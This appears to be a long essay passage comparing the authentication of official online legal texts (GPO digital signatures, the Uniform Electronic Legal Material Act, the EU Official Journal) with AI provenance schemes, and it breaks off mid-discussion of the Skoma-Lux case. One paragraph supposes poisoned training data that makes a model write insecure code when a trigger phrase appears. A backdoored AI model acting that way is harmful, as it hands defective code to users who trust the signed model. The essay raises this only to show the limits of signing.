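# What the authentication of official electronic legal texts predicts for AI provenance schemes

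## Background: printed law, digital signatures and synthetic media

Authenticating an official legal text means letting readers confirm that their copy came from the government's publisher and has not changed since. Such texts include statutes, regulations and gazettes, the periodicals in which governments announce their official acts. For centuries these texts were on paper, and authenticating them needed little thought. Since about 2000, governments have moved the law into electronic files, and some have stopped printing parts of it. They have had to find new ways to show that a file is official, unaltered and permanently available.

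AI provenance schemes attempt something similar for material that artificial intelligence produces or could have produced. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. The US Government Printing Office (GPO), which publishes federal documents and was renamed the Government Publishing Office in 2014, has authenticated new federal laws since 2007 (Germain, 2012, *Worldwide Access to Foreign Law*). Comparable schemes for photographs and AI output came well over a decade later. The legal schemes therefore offer evidence of which parts of the job governments managed, which they put off, and whether readers used the results.

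An official text is the version that law or a competent authority designates as authoritative. An authentic text comes from its stated source and has not changed since that source issued it. A page on a legislature's website may be official even if readers cannot verify its authenticity, and an authentic copy of a convenience edition has no official standing. Authenticating a text does not establish that its content is true.

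### Why readers trusted printed law

A printed page is hard to change after the fact because the ink is fixed, erasures show, and a reader who doubts one copy can compare it with another. The prefatory note to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (UELMA, 2011), a model law for US states, gives much the same account and adds that readers have learned from long experience when to trust a printed document. The publisher was also usually known, either a government office or a firm under contract to it. To falsify a state's reported cases, a forger would have had to print altered volumes and place them in every law firm, government office and law school, a possibility that Stevens and Edwards (2009) call "very remote" in *State Primary Law Materials in a Digital Era*.

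Copies in separate hands also constrained the government itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Depository Library Program* traces the US system of depository libraries to 1813, when Congress ordered extra copies of its journals for the executive and legislature of every state. By 2002 there were 1,310 such libraries. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Geological Survey wanted libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies. According to the Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002), the agency had to ask in writing. The Superintendent of Documents, the GPO official who runs the depository programme, then wrote to the 335 libraries that held the disc, and GPO published the letter in a newsletter for all the others. A librarian challenged the request, and by January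 GPO was explaining its actions in a press release. Such recalls were rare, with only 20 titles out of 230,019 recalled since fiscal year 1995.

The libraries had no legal right to refuse, since the copies remained federal property, and GPO had no power to refuse the agency. In 2004, however, publicity was enough to reverse an order to destroy documents. The Center for Effective Government's *Justice Dept. Asks for Destruction of Documents, Later Rescinds* (2004) reports that on July 20, at the Justice Department's request, the Superintendent told libraries to destroy five documents, including a public law and materials that lawyers used to help clients recover seized property. Librarians protested, and the American Library Association filed a freedom-of-information request for the documents, according to WisBlawg's *Department of Justice Rescinds Order for Libraries to Destroy Documents*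 (2004). The department withdrew its request within ten days.

So a government could still withdraw a printed text, but not quietly. The protection came from physical copies in several hundred buildings that the publisher did not run. The copies did not have to be paper, since the water-supply title was already digital.

### The move online and the 2007 survey

On a website, by contrast, the publisher keeps one master copy and sends each reader a new copy on request. A change to the master therefore reaches everyone at once and leaves no older copy on a shelf to compare it with. The file also passes through other computers on its way to the reader. According to UELMA's prefatory note, someone could alter it, by accident or on purpose, wherever a machine stores, transfers or opens it, and the reader would have almost no chance of noticing.

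States moved online anyway, because it was quick and saved printing costs. Michigan shows how uneven the result could be. In 2003 its legislature made the web versions of the state's regulations official and dropped the duty to print them. For its compiled statutes, only print counted as official, but the state had not printed a compilation since 1979, and the legislature did not guarantee the accuracy of the version on its website. A lawyer who wanted the official wording had to consult the individual acts. The courts posted opinions online first in an unofficial version and later in a corrected one, which they marked with a small picture of a book. Stevens and Edwards, who describe all this, also report that in 2001 Arkansas attorneys ran into a critical omission in a major legal publisher's electronic text of a court decision.

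In 2005 Claire Germain, then president of the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL), asked which states, if any, had adopted web versions of their law as official and authentic, and nobody knew. Volunteer law librarians surveyed all fifty states in 2006, and AALL published the *State-by-State Report on Authentication of Online Legal Resources* in March 2007. The survey covered six kinds of source: statutes, session laws (the acts of each legislative session in order), administrative codes, administrative registers, high court opinions, and intermediate appellate court opinions.

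Baish and Holterhoff (2007) report in *AALL Authentication Report and National Summit* that ten states and the District of Columbia had between them designated 23 online sources as official, most of them regulatory. Five of those states (Alaska, Indiana, New Mexico, Tennessee and Utah) had stopped printing at least one source, leaving the web version as the only official text. Of the five, only Utah required the state to keep that version permanently available. In eight states the evidence about official status conflicted; for example, a site might use the word "official" without citing a statute or court rule. No state authenticated any of its online law or gave readers a standard way to check it.

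That last finding is stronger than it looks because the standard was fairly loose. According to Badertscher's summary of the report in *How Trustworthy Are State-Level Primary Legal Resources on the Web?*, digital signatures were one of several acceptable methods, and sound archival procedures could also have counted. But the survey examined whether readers could check a text, not whether anyone had tampered with one. Its verdict that state online law was "not sufficiently trustworthy" means that readers lacked a way to verify the texts, and is not evidence that the websites were wrong.

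For a practising lawyer, the difference between the printed Code and its online copy hardly mattered. Coggins (2008), in *Virginia Law*, imagines a judge asking for a copy of a code section and the lawyer handing over a printout from the state's own website. Virginia's state law librarian had concluded that such sites were suitable for finding the law but not for citing it. The online Code had the same text as the printed version, but nothing on the site indicated its legal status.

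AALL held a national summit in April 2007 that led to UELMA four years later. Kowlowitz (2012), in *Opening Government's Official Legal Materials*, reports from AALL's follow-up survey that by 2010 fourteen states were replacing official print with online sources, but very few had done anything about authentication. States were still attaching disclaimers to texts they called official. It is not very surprising that states began dropping print before they authenticated the online texts, because dropping print saves money at once, while authentication costs money and has no visible benefit until somebody disputes a text.

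### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

GPO had the same problem on a larger scale. By 2012 more than 95 percent of its documents began as electronic files, its chief technology officer told FedTech (*Keeping It Real*, 2012). GPO responded by adding digital signatures to PDF files, and readers can check the signatures in ordinary Adobe software. The technique has several parts, each of which closes a gap left by the one before.

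A hash, also called a digest, is a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good hash function gives an unrelated value if even one character changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits and is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash.

A toy digest can be computed by numbering the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adding up the letters of a sentence, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. In the one-line statute "The court may extend time", the five words add up to 33, 77, 39, 72 and 47, which makes 268. Dividing 268 by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, so the digest is 4.

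A hash alone proves little, because whoever alters the statute can compute a new hash and post it beside the new text. The publisher needs to mark the digest in a way that nobody else can imitate, and a digital signature does this. The publisher holds a pair of keys, one secret and one public. In RSA, a long-established signature method, both keys share a number that is the product of two primes, the modulus. Here the modulus is 33, or 3 × 11, the public exponent is 3 and the secret exponent is 7. To sign, the publisher raises the digest to the power 7 and keeps the remainder:

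$$4^7 = 16384 = 496 \times 33 + 16$$

The signature is 16, and the publisher sends it out with the statute. A reader who has the public key (33 and 3) cubes it:

$$16^3 = 4096 = 124 \times 33 + 4$$

That gives back 4. The reader then computes the digest of the received text, also gets 4, and accepts the copy. The exponents undo each other because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. When the modulus is 33, the product of the primes 3 and 11, raising a number from 0 to 32 to the 21st power and taking the remainder returns the original number.

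Suppose somebody changes "may" to "shall", so that the text reads "The court shall extend time". "Shall" adds up to 52 where "may" came to 39, so the total rises to 281 and the digest becomes 17. The signature still yields 4, so the check fails, even though the altered sentence reads perfectly well. To pass the check, the forger would need the signature that matches 17, which is 8, and calculating it requires the secret exponent.

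With numbers this small, the forger could try all 33 possibilities, or factor 33 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys commonly use a modulus of 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and their security depends on that number being hard to factor. The toy hash is also weak, since any rearrangement of the same letters gives the same total. Real systems also pad the digest with extra data before signing it, but otherwise follow the same steps.

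A failed signature check does not show which word changed, or whether a criminal or a faulty conversion program changed it. The signature covers the exact contents of the file, so converting a signed PDF into a web page loses the proof even if every word stays the same. If a clerk introduces an error before signing, the text will still pass the check. A forger who cannot produce a valid signature can remove the old one and circulate the text without it, and readers who do not expect a signature will have no warning.

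Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an impostor could sign a false statute and publish the matching public key under the state's name, and the signature would pass the mathematical check. Readers therefore need to know whose key it is, which is the purpose of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority after it has seen proof of identity. Lisa Russell, a GPO manager, explained the arrangement to librarians using the example of an Iowa driver's licence. A stranger accepts the licence because the state's Department of Transportation issued it, and accepts the department because the State of Iowa vouches for it. Similarly, the checking software follows a path from GPO's certificate up to an authority that it already accepts. The list of authorities a program accepts is its trust list,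 and the choice of who goes on it matters at least as much as the mathematics.

A digital signature alone does not reliably show when a file was signed. Certificates expire and secret keys sometimes leak, and a thief with a stolen key could sign a false statute and date it to last year. A timestamp guards against this. An independent party takes the hash of the file, adds the current time and signs the two together, without needing to see the text. The timestamp shows that the file existed by that moment, but not who wrote it or how much older it might be. According to the references in *Why Authentication Procedures Matter for US and UK Public Legal Resources* (Matthews, 2008), the reading list for AALL's 2007 summit already included hashing and time-stamping, with a US Postal Service product called the Electronic Post Mark as the example. The cryptography that law publishers needed was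 therefore already on sale when the survey found that no state was using it.

### Synthetic media, AI answers and model files

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that software has generated or substantially altered. Editing tools have long existed, but generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, much as the web made it easy to alter a statute convincingly. *Official, Authenticated, Preserved, and Accessible*, a 2013 Library of Congress blog post, already attributed readers' doubts about digital documents to how easily they can be altered. Anyone looking at a news photograph now faces the same questions as a lawyer with a printout of a statute: who issued it, and has anyone changed it since?

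AI model files are the closest match to official legal texts. A developer releases a model as files of numerical parameters, other people copy them from site to site, and users want to know that their copy is complete and comes from that developer. As with a statute, there is one known publisher and an exact file, and model signing applies the steps above almost unchanged.

The approach used for legal texts suits pictures and recordings less well, because they have no official version and come from millions of people and devices. Websites also routinely shrink and recompress them, which breaks a signature over the exact file. Viewers often want to know how a picture came about, and comparing it with an original would not tell them. Content Credentials, signed provenance records that accompany a picture or recording, are the main attempt to supply that history.

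AI answers are the third thing people want to sign. A signature could show that a particular service produced particular words and that nobody has edited them, which would be useful when a screenshot of a chatbot's reply turns up in a dispute. But people copy answers a sentence at a time, and a sentence pasted into an email is no longer signed. A signature would also be valid even if the answer were false.

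## What it means for a record to be authentic

In everyday English, people also call a thing authentic to mean that they believe it, so it is easy to confuse a valid signature with a true statement. Five properties of documents need separate names: official status, authenticity, integrity, reliability and truth.

A birth certificate can illustrate the differences between official status, authenticity, integrity, reliability and truth. It is official if the law treats it as the authoritative record of the birth. It is authentic if the registrar's office issued it and nobody has altered it since. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. This is a weaker condition than authenticity, because a forged certificate has integrity as long as it stays as the forger made it. It is reliable if the registrar made it in a way that justifies treating it as proof of the birth, for instance by working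 from the hospital's notice within a few days. It is true if the child was born on the date it gives.

Archivists learned what makes a record authentic through long experience with forgeries. According to *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), a document in the ancient world counted as authentic because a temple, treasury or public archive kept it, so people deposited forgeries there so that they would be accepted as authentic. Rulers and popes later issued rules for recognising forgeries by their form. In 1681 the French Benedictine Jean Mabillon took up the problem and founded diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being and what their form reveals.

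Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, uses diplomatics to show that a document can be authentic in one sense but not in another. A certificate that follows every bureaucratic rule can still state the wrong date of birth, which makes it legally genuine but historically false. When fire or war destroyed a charter, some medieval owners wrote a new one with the same content and put a counterfeit seal on it, producing a forgery that contained true information.

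In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti complained that the makers of electronic records were neglecting reliability, focusing on electronic seals and timestamps while creating the records more carelessly than ever. In this account, a record is reliable when it can stand for the fact it describes. That depends on a complete form, normally with a date and a signature, and on a controlled procedure that settles who may make the record and how. Sealing a casual electronic message makes it authentic but no more reliable.

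A record can also be intact without anyone being able to show it. In 1996 a Canadian inquiry into the army's deployment to Somalia examined a database of military message traffic and found blank entries, missing serial numbers and duplicates. Investigators found no evidence of tampering, but they could not rule it out because the security system was ineffective and nobody had audited it. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record (Duranti, 2001, *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*).

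### Four definitions in use

Law librarians, government printers, EU lawyers and archivists all use the word "authentic", and they do not mean quite the same thing by it.

In its 2007 survey report, AALL called a text authentic if a government entity had verified that it was complete and unaltered compared with the version that its originator "approved or published". The Uniform Law Commission adopted this definition in UELMA's prefatory note and specified that the originator is the official publisher. If a legislature approves one wording and the publisher's staff type another, a copy could be compared with either version under AALL's definition. UELMA uses the published version and does not cover what happens inside government before official publication. A copy of the mistyped text would therefore pass authentication, and a court would presume it accurate, although a party could offer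 proof that it was not.

The glossary on GPO's *Authentication* page defines "authentic content" in nearly the same words as AALL. But it defines "authenticity" more narrowly, as verified identity, source and ownership, and treats unchanged data as a separate matter called data integrity. Integrity in the glossary runs from the creation of the data to its reception, but the signature on a GPO file covers a shorter period. The reason for signing that GPO gives in each file is that nobody has altered the document since GPO released it, so the signature doesn't cover changes made between the drafting agency and GPO. The glossary also uses "official" more loosely than the law does. It counts content as official if it comes from an official source, including material that GPO has gathered from agency websites, whether or not any law makes that version authoritative.

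In EU law, "authentic" means legally binding, and the electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal is the authentic one. According to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*, if the website fails, the Publications Office prints the journal instead, and once the site is working again the electronic version becomes the only authentic one. The printed copies then lose their authenticity even though their text hasn't changed, which would be impossible in the senses of the word that AALL and GPO use.

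This is an old meaning of the word. *Authenticity or Bust* (Duncan, 2009) shows that English dictionaries from 1604 to the middle of the twentieth century mostly defined "authentic" as "having authority".

Archivists take their definition from InterPARES, an international project on preserving electronic records that began in 1999 under Duranti's direction. A record is authentic if someone can establish its identity (the attributes, such as author and date, that distinguish it from other records) and demonstrate its integrity. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* reports one refinement that matters for AI, which is that a record needs to be whole and undamaged only in what is essential to it. A hash changes when any part of a file does, so it changes if a website shrinks a photograph, even though an archivist might say that nothing essential has changed. Under the archivists' definition,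 a person has to decide what is essential, because colour matters in a map but may not matter in a letter.

MacNeil also distinguishes authenticity from authentication. Authentication is a declaration that a record is authentic, made at a particular moment by someone with the authority to make it. A record can be authentic even if nobody has declared it so, and a declaration can be wrong.

All four definitions leave out truth. This didn't matter for law publishers, because the official wording of a statute creates the rule. A reader who knows that a copy is official, authentic and current therefore knows what the law says. But a photograph or a chatbot's answer describes something outside itself, and no authority can make it true by declaring it official. The experience with legal texts predicts that AI provenance schemes can establish source and integrity, but won't assure users that the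 content is correct, as official status did for lawyers.

### From "signed" to "believable"

Archivists do allow a step from the record to its truth. In Duranti's account, people may presume that a record is truthful if it is both reliable and authentic. The popular version of the inference, "it is signed, so it can be believed", drops reliability. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

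1. The check succeeds, so someone holding a particular secret key signed exactly this file.
2. The key belongs to the named publisher, and nobody else has used it.
3. The publisher issued the file as the kind of thing the reader takes it to be, such as a statute, a news photograph or a working model.
4. When this publisher issues something of that kind, its content is generally right.

If all four premises hold, it is reasonable to believe the content. Cryptography supports the first premise very strongly. The second depends on certificates and on how well the publisher guards its key. GPO's glossary defines "technical non-repudiation" as the assurance that a given key made a signature, while "legal non-repudiation" depends on how well anyone can establish who controlled that key. Together these two premises amount to authenticity, and mathematics cannot support the other two.

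Suppose a legislature means to give tenants 30 days to appeal an eviction, but the bill it passes gives them 3, and the state signs the file correctly. The text is official, authentic and intact. If "right" means what the legislators intended, the premise that the publisher's content is right is false. But the signed text correctly states the law in force until the legislature amends it or a court interprets it in a way that corrects the mistake.

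GPO's glossary is a clearer example, because a glossary can be wrong. It defines a digital signature as a hash encrypted with the signer's public key, but the signer uses the private key, as the glossary's own entry for "private key" correctly states. GPO is the federal office responsible for authenticating documents, and the error is on its page about authentication. A signature on that page would have authenticated the text without correcting the error.

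A copy without a signature may be entirely accurate, but software has nothing to check. GPO tells readers who want to highlight a signed PDF to print it to a new PDF first. The new file has the same words and still displays GPO's seal of authenticity, but it no longer has a signature, so the picture of the seal proves nothing. The EU's consolidated texts, which merge a law with its later amendments, are in a similar position. They are often the most convenient version to read, but they are "of documentary value only".

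The lack of a signature is not in itself a reason to disbelieve a record. Lawyers had a good reason to make a similar inference under the old rules on the Official Journal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2007 that putting an act online did not count as publishing it, so authorities could not enforce it against individuals, however accurate the online copy was. But that ruling concerned legal effect. Disbelieving unsigned pictures would do real damage as long as most cameras and websites do not produce signed records. In January 2026 Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos for a living, expected wide use of such records to be at least a year away, according to Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*. Until they are widely used, one should expect an honest photograph to lack one.

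On January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest inside a church. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of Levy Armstrong looking composed as officers led her away. About half an hour later, the White House account on X posted an altered version that showed her weeping, with a caption that called her a "far-left agitator". The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reconstructed this sequence with image search tools. One of her lawyers, who was at the arrest, said she had been calm. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the altered picture looked highly realistic and had no visible sign of alteration.

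Nobody disputed the source of the picture. The account was official, and White House staff stood by the post. If the White House had signed the file, the signature would have been valid, and a statement like GPO's, that nobody had altered the picture since the White House released it, would have been accurate. The picture was an authentic White House post but a fake photograph of the arrest. Duncan objects to defining an authentic record as one that is "what it purports to be", arguing that a claim cannot make itself true. This case raises another problem with that definition, because one file can purport to be two things at once.

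Which premise failed depends on whether the White House was publishing a meme or a news photograph. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, answered critics that "the memes will continue". If the post was a meme, the White House did not issue it as the kind of thing many readers took it to be. If it was a news photograph, its content was wrong. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the word "meme" looked like an attempt to shield officials from criticism. The ambiguity protected them, and a signature would have removed it only if the signed record had included the history of the edit.

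The Intercept ran the picture through the detector for SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools place in images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had manipulated the picture, but a later test indicated that it was authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy. Comparing the picture with an earlier copy settled the matter, and readers of printed law caught doubtful pages the same way.

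Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded city hall and attaches a signed record that names the generator and the date. The record is authentic and everything it states is true, but there was no flood. A reader who takes a valid record to mean that the pictured event happened would be wrong. Murray and Sternfeld, writing for a group of archivists led by the Library of Congress, state in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that trust in a source's authenticity does not extend to the truth of its content.

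The provenance record is also a document that somebody made, so its own reliability is in question too. If careless software signs a statement that a camera took the picture, the statement is worthless even though the signature is valid. A reader commenting on Potter, Brador and Murray's 2025 blog post, *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, warned the same group of archivists that attackers had found ways to alter provenance records and forge watermarks.

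Suppose someone slips poisoned examples into a model's training data, so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The developer doesn't notice and signs the files. Every download passes the signature check, and every user receives the defect. The developer did issue these files as its model, so the failure is in the assumption that its models generally work as described.

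Archivists would look for the remedy in how the model was created, asking who could change the training data, what tests the developer ran, and who approved the release. A 2008 framework from the second InterPARES project, excerpted by InterPARES Trust, makes a record's creator solely responsible for its reliability. Signing still narrows the search for the cause of a defect, because a user who finds one can rule out tampering by a download site.

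### Holding the source to account

Defenders of signing can accept all of this and still argue that signatures give people a reason to believe what they read, because a signature ties a publisher to its statements. If a statement turns out to be false, readers know whom to blame and courts know whom to summon, and a publisher that expects this will take more care. Accountability would then support the premise that the publisher's content is generally right, which signatures cannot support directly. Duranti's account of records supports this idea, since it holds that the function of a signature is to make the signer responsible for the record's content.

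But Duranti also doubts that a digital signature does this. In the 2001 article she calls it "a seal" for all practical purposes, because people use it to verify where a record came from and whether it is intact. Much depends on what the signer has agreed to answer for. GPO takes responsibility for the file reaching the reader unaltered from its servers, and would reasonably refuse to answer for the wisdom or accuracy of a congressional report. A company whose software automatically signs millions of generated images hardly vouches for what they depict.

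The arrest photograph is a fair test of the reply because its attribution was as good as it could be. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the day after the post, so readers soon had evidence against the picture. The consequences were slight. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept he would try to use the post as evidence of a political prosecution, but another, Ron Kuby, did not expect a judge to dismiss the case or impose a meaningful sanction. In September, *Trump Edits Melania Out of Weird AI Photo* (Olmsted, 2026) reported that President Trump had heavily edited a photograph of himself with Xi Jinping, removing Melania Trump and leaving in an aide.

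This is close to the worst case for accountability, because the White House has no competitor that readers could switch to. The reply is much stronger for a photo agency, which would risk its customers and reputation by selling an altered arrest picture. Even for the White House, attribution had some effect. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that such posts erode the trust people should have in the federal government to provide verified information. Readers who know the source can at least be more skeptical of what it publishes next. A signature makes that possible by linking each new item to the publisher's record, which helps a lot when the record is long and very little when a publisher signs something for the first time.

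## How an electronic text becomes the official one

A signature can show who issued a file, but only someone with legal authority can make the file official. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union took nearly opposite approaches to this. American states can adopt a model act on official electronic law and still leave their own online law unofficial, as most adopting states have done with their codes. The EU made the electronic edition of its Official Journal the only legally binding one from July 1, 2013.

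### When the duties begin under UELMA

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, writes model statutes that each legislature can adopt, amend or ignore. Its Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA), approved in July 2011, covers a state's constitution, session laws, code and agency rules, and a legislature can add other material, such as court opinions. The state names an official publisher for each kind of text, which must be a public agency, officer or employee even if a company prints the books. The publisher of an official electronic text must authenticate it, preserve it and keep it permanently available to the public.

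Section 4 of the act sets out when an electronic text becomes official. A publisher that issues legal material only in electronic form must designate that version as official and take on the act's duties. A publisher that also issues the material in another form, which in practice means print, may designate the electronic version as official, and takes on the duties only if it does. A state that still prints its code can therefore enact UELMA and put the code online without having any duties to online readers under the act, as long as it never designates the online version as official. The commentary only suggests that such a state tell online readers where to find the official text.

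Under section 5, the publisher must give users a way to check whether their copy matches the one it published. The act does not specify a technology. Its commentary mentions GPO's digital signatures and the hashes that Utah used for its administrative code, and it advises each publisher to keep one "baseline" copy to compare all others against.

Under Section 6, a court must presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy, and a party who disputes this has to show that the text is more likely than not to be inauthentic. Suppose a builder is suing a city and they disagree about the filing deadline. The builder produces an authenticated file of the code that gives 90 days, and the city produces a printout that gives 60. The builder does not need a witness from the publisher's office, because the city has to persuade the court that something is wrong with the file. The presumption also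 applies across state lines if both states have adopted the act. But according to the commentary, printed law books already carry the same presumption, so a state with official printed volumes gains very little in court by making the online text official as well.

Section 7 requires publishers to preserve the material, on paper or electronically. A publisher that chooses electronic storage has to protect the integrity of the files, back them up, plan for disasters and keep the material usable as formats change. Section 8 requires permanent public access, though under the commentary, a computer available in a state office during business hours would be enough. States may charge reasonable fees.

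The preservation duty covers any text that "is or was" official, so a state that designates its online code and later withdraws the designation must still preserve everything it published in the meantime. The drafters expected electronic preservation to cost about the same as storing books, but a state that keeps its printed volumes pays for both. Designation is therefore a permanent commitment with a modest legal benefit, and nobody can compel a state that prints its laws to designate an electronic version. UELMA also appoints no one to check on states that do. The drafters counted it as an advantage that the act creates no new offices and needs no oversight by courts or agencies.

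### Many enactments, few official codes

Colorado was the first state to enact UELMA, in April 2012, and twelve states had enacted it by the end of 2014. The total had reached 24 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands by 2025. In the spring of that year, only six of these 26 jurisdictions had made their online codes official: the District of Columbia, Hawaii, Iowa, Minnesota, Ohio and the Virgin Islands.

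The figure of six counts only codes, so it understates how much authentication states do. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Implementation Plan for the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2020) lists California, Colorado and Illinois among the states that digitally sign legal material, and none of the three is among the six. Some states also authenticated texts before they had the act, or without it. Arkansas was signing its court opinions by 2011, but its legislature did not enact UELMA until 2025. So a state can sign a file, which lets readers check its source, without designating it as the official text.

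Coverage also varies by jurisdiction. The drafters made court opinions optional because in some states the legislature may have no power to tell the courts how to publish. LLRX's *State Legal Information Census*, based on visits to every state's legal websites in late 2015, found that five of the first twelve enacting states had included appellate decisions. The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments*, a table of 24 enactments that omits the two most recent, explicitly lists court decisions for eight jurisdictions.

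The two latest enactments do not change this pattern. Montana's act, in force since October 1, 2025, copies the Uniform Law Commission's optional rule for material that also exists in print. It also amends an older section so that a state code prepared under either the existing publication rules or UELMA counts as official. This allows an official online code but does not require one. The Arkansas act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025), and its sections follow the same order as the model act's.

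### Texas: a law with nothing to apply to

Texas enacted UELMA in 2019 and required its officials to write a plan for carrying it out. The plan concluded that the act did not yet apply to any of the texts it examined, which were the session laws and the agency rules. (Legislative staff were to report separately on the constitution.)

In 2011 the Texas legislature repealed the requirement that the Secretary of State print the session laws, and since the 2013 session the Secretary has posted them online as PDF files. The Secretary still binds the original paper bills and sends them to the state archives, where anyone can ask to read them in the search room. UELMA defines publishing broadly enough to include displaying or presenting a text to the public, and the Texas State Library and Archives Commission concluded that keeping the bills in this way was publication. The mandatory rule, which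 covers laws published only electronically, therefore did not apply. Because designating the electronic version as official was optional, the plan set no timeline for it, and the Secretary had not done it.

This is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves the mandatory rule for statutes with almost no effect, since any state that keeps its signed bills on paper in a public archive could reason the same way. Ignorance of the act's purpose cannot explain the result, because Barbara Bintliff, the law professor who had served as reporter to UELMA's drafting committee, sat on the Texas committee that wrote the plan.

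The official version of Texas agency rules was the set of paper copies on file with the Secretary of State. Only private publishers offered the compiled Texas Administrative Code in print. The Secretary's online version was up to date and searchable but not official, and the committee reported no plans to authenticate it.

The Secretary did agree to provide copies of recent session laws that readers could authenticate, "as a courtesy". The job was small, since the 2019 session had produced 1,564 PDF files, the equivalent of five and a half archive boxes. But the courtesy copies would not be presumed accurate in court, because UELMA's presumption covers only texts that a publisher authenticates under the act, and the act's authentication rule covers only official texts. The Secretary also had no duty to provide the copies and could stop at any time.

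### Cost, choice and demand

Cost is an obvious possible reason so few jurisdictions went from enactment to an official code. Legislatures usually ask their staff to estimate what a bill will cost, and the American Association of Law Libraries collected these estimates. Comparing them with the list of official codes provides some evidence on whether cost was the reason.

| Jurisdiction | Estimate at enactment | Online code official in spring 2025 |
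|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Probably more than $100,000 a year | Yes |
| Colorado | $198,912 | No |
| Utah | $178,000 once, then $45,000 ongoing | No |
| California | $135,000 to $165,000 to set up, then $40,000 to $70,000 a year | No |
| North Dakota | $85,000 once, plus $30,000 every two years | No |
| Maryland | $28,500 in the first year, then $20,500 | No |
| Indiana | $30,000 to $50,000 once, if outside programmers do the work | No |
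| Thirteen jurisdictions | "No fiscal impact" | Four yes, nine no |

The remaining entries give no usable figure. Staff in Oregon and Texas expected minimal or insignificant costs, staff in Michigan could not estimate them, and the Virgin Islands had no fiscal note.

Money was probably not the main obstacle, since nine of the thirteen jurisdictions that expected no cost had not gone ahead. Ohio went ahead despite having the highest recurring estimate in the table. Its staff thought the state would need a new contract with a vendor such as LexisNexis or Westlaw, and based the figure on earlier bids for publishing the code. The Texas plan describes two cheaper options, a program that Minnesota's statutes office wrote for itself and a platform that a nonprofit, the Open Law Library, provides to the District of Columbia. Both jurisdictions have official online codes.

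Cost may still matter a little. One of the seven jurisdictions with a dollar estimate had an official code, against four of the thirteen that expected no cost, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion, and the estimates are forecasts rather than actual spending. "No fiscal impact" can mean two things. Staff may have thought that the publisher could do the work with its existing people and software, as Indiana's did for the state supreme court. Or they may have noticed that the act would require nothing, and so cost nothing, until somebody designated a text. Texas fits the second reading, since its staff expected no significant cost and, according to the plan that followed, the state had no duty to fund.

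The optional rule explains more. Texas cited it as the reason for having no timeline, and in every state that prints, it removes any legal consequence for doing nothing. The drafters made the rule optional because they wanted to leave decisions about format to the states. A stricter act might also have won fewer enactments, since legislatures are free to reject a uniform law. But the rule doesn't explain why states would want to do nothing, and for that one has to look at who was asking for official online law.

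There is very little sign that ordinary users asked for authentication. UELMA requires publishers to consider users' needs, and the Texas plan has a section on them. There the Texas State Library and Archives Commission listed the criteria it applies to any new service, such as ease of use and free access, and promised to advise during development, but it reported no survey or count of requests. The Uniform Law Commission's *A Few Facts about the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2019) lists the law librarians' association and the Council of State Governments among the act's endorsers. Law librarians manage legal information for a living, and the council is an organisation of state officials, so neither endorsement shows demand from ordinary readers.

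Demand for reading the law online, by contrast, has long been strong. Estonia's online gazette was getting about 500,000 page views a day in 2007, in a country of some 1.3 million people, and American lawyers were already using state websites whose legal status nobody had settled. Once readers have a free, current and searchable text, they notice the benefit of official status only in a dispute. Low demand for authentication fits the pattern better than cost does, although the evidence is weak in that nobody seems to have measured this demand, and people rarely ask for a check they have never been offered. Even a small expense is hard for a publisher to justify when it brings no thanks from readers and no advantage in court over the existing printed books.

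States most likely delayed because the act let them and readers gave them no reason to hurry. The people who care about official status are mostly litigants, and in Europe one of them, a wine merchant, forced a court to rule on it.

### Skoma-Lux and the Official Journal

EU customs rules began to bind the Czech Republic when it joined the EU on May 1, 2004. That September, the customs office in Olomouc fined Skoma-Lux, an importer, for misclassifying a red wine called Kagor VK on several dates between March and May. The company replied that, for the dates after accession, the authorities were enforcing a regulation that had not yet appeared in Czech in the Official Journal.

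The facts in the Court of Justice's *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007) strongly favoured online publication. The Czech text of the regulation had been on the EUR-Lex website since November 23, 2003, and the EU's publications office had displayed a printed version at its premises from April 30, 2004. The Official Journal published the same wording on August 27, 2004. Skoma-Lux traded internationally and could be expected to know the customs rules. The referring Czech court thought that most interested people read the law electronically anyway, and the Estonian government argued that "informed nationals" who used the internet should not escape a rule they could easily have looked up. But the Czech government sided with Skoma-Lux on the main point, against its own customs office.

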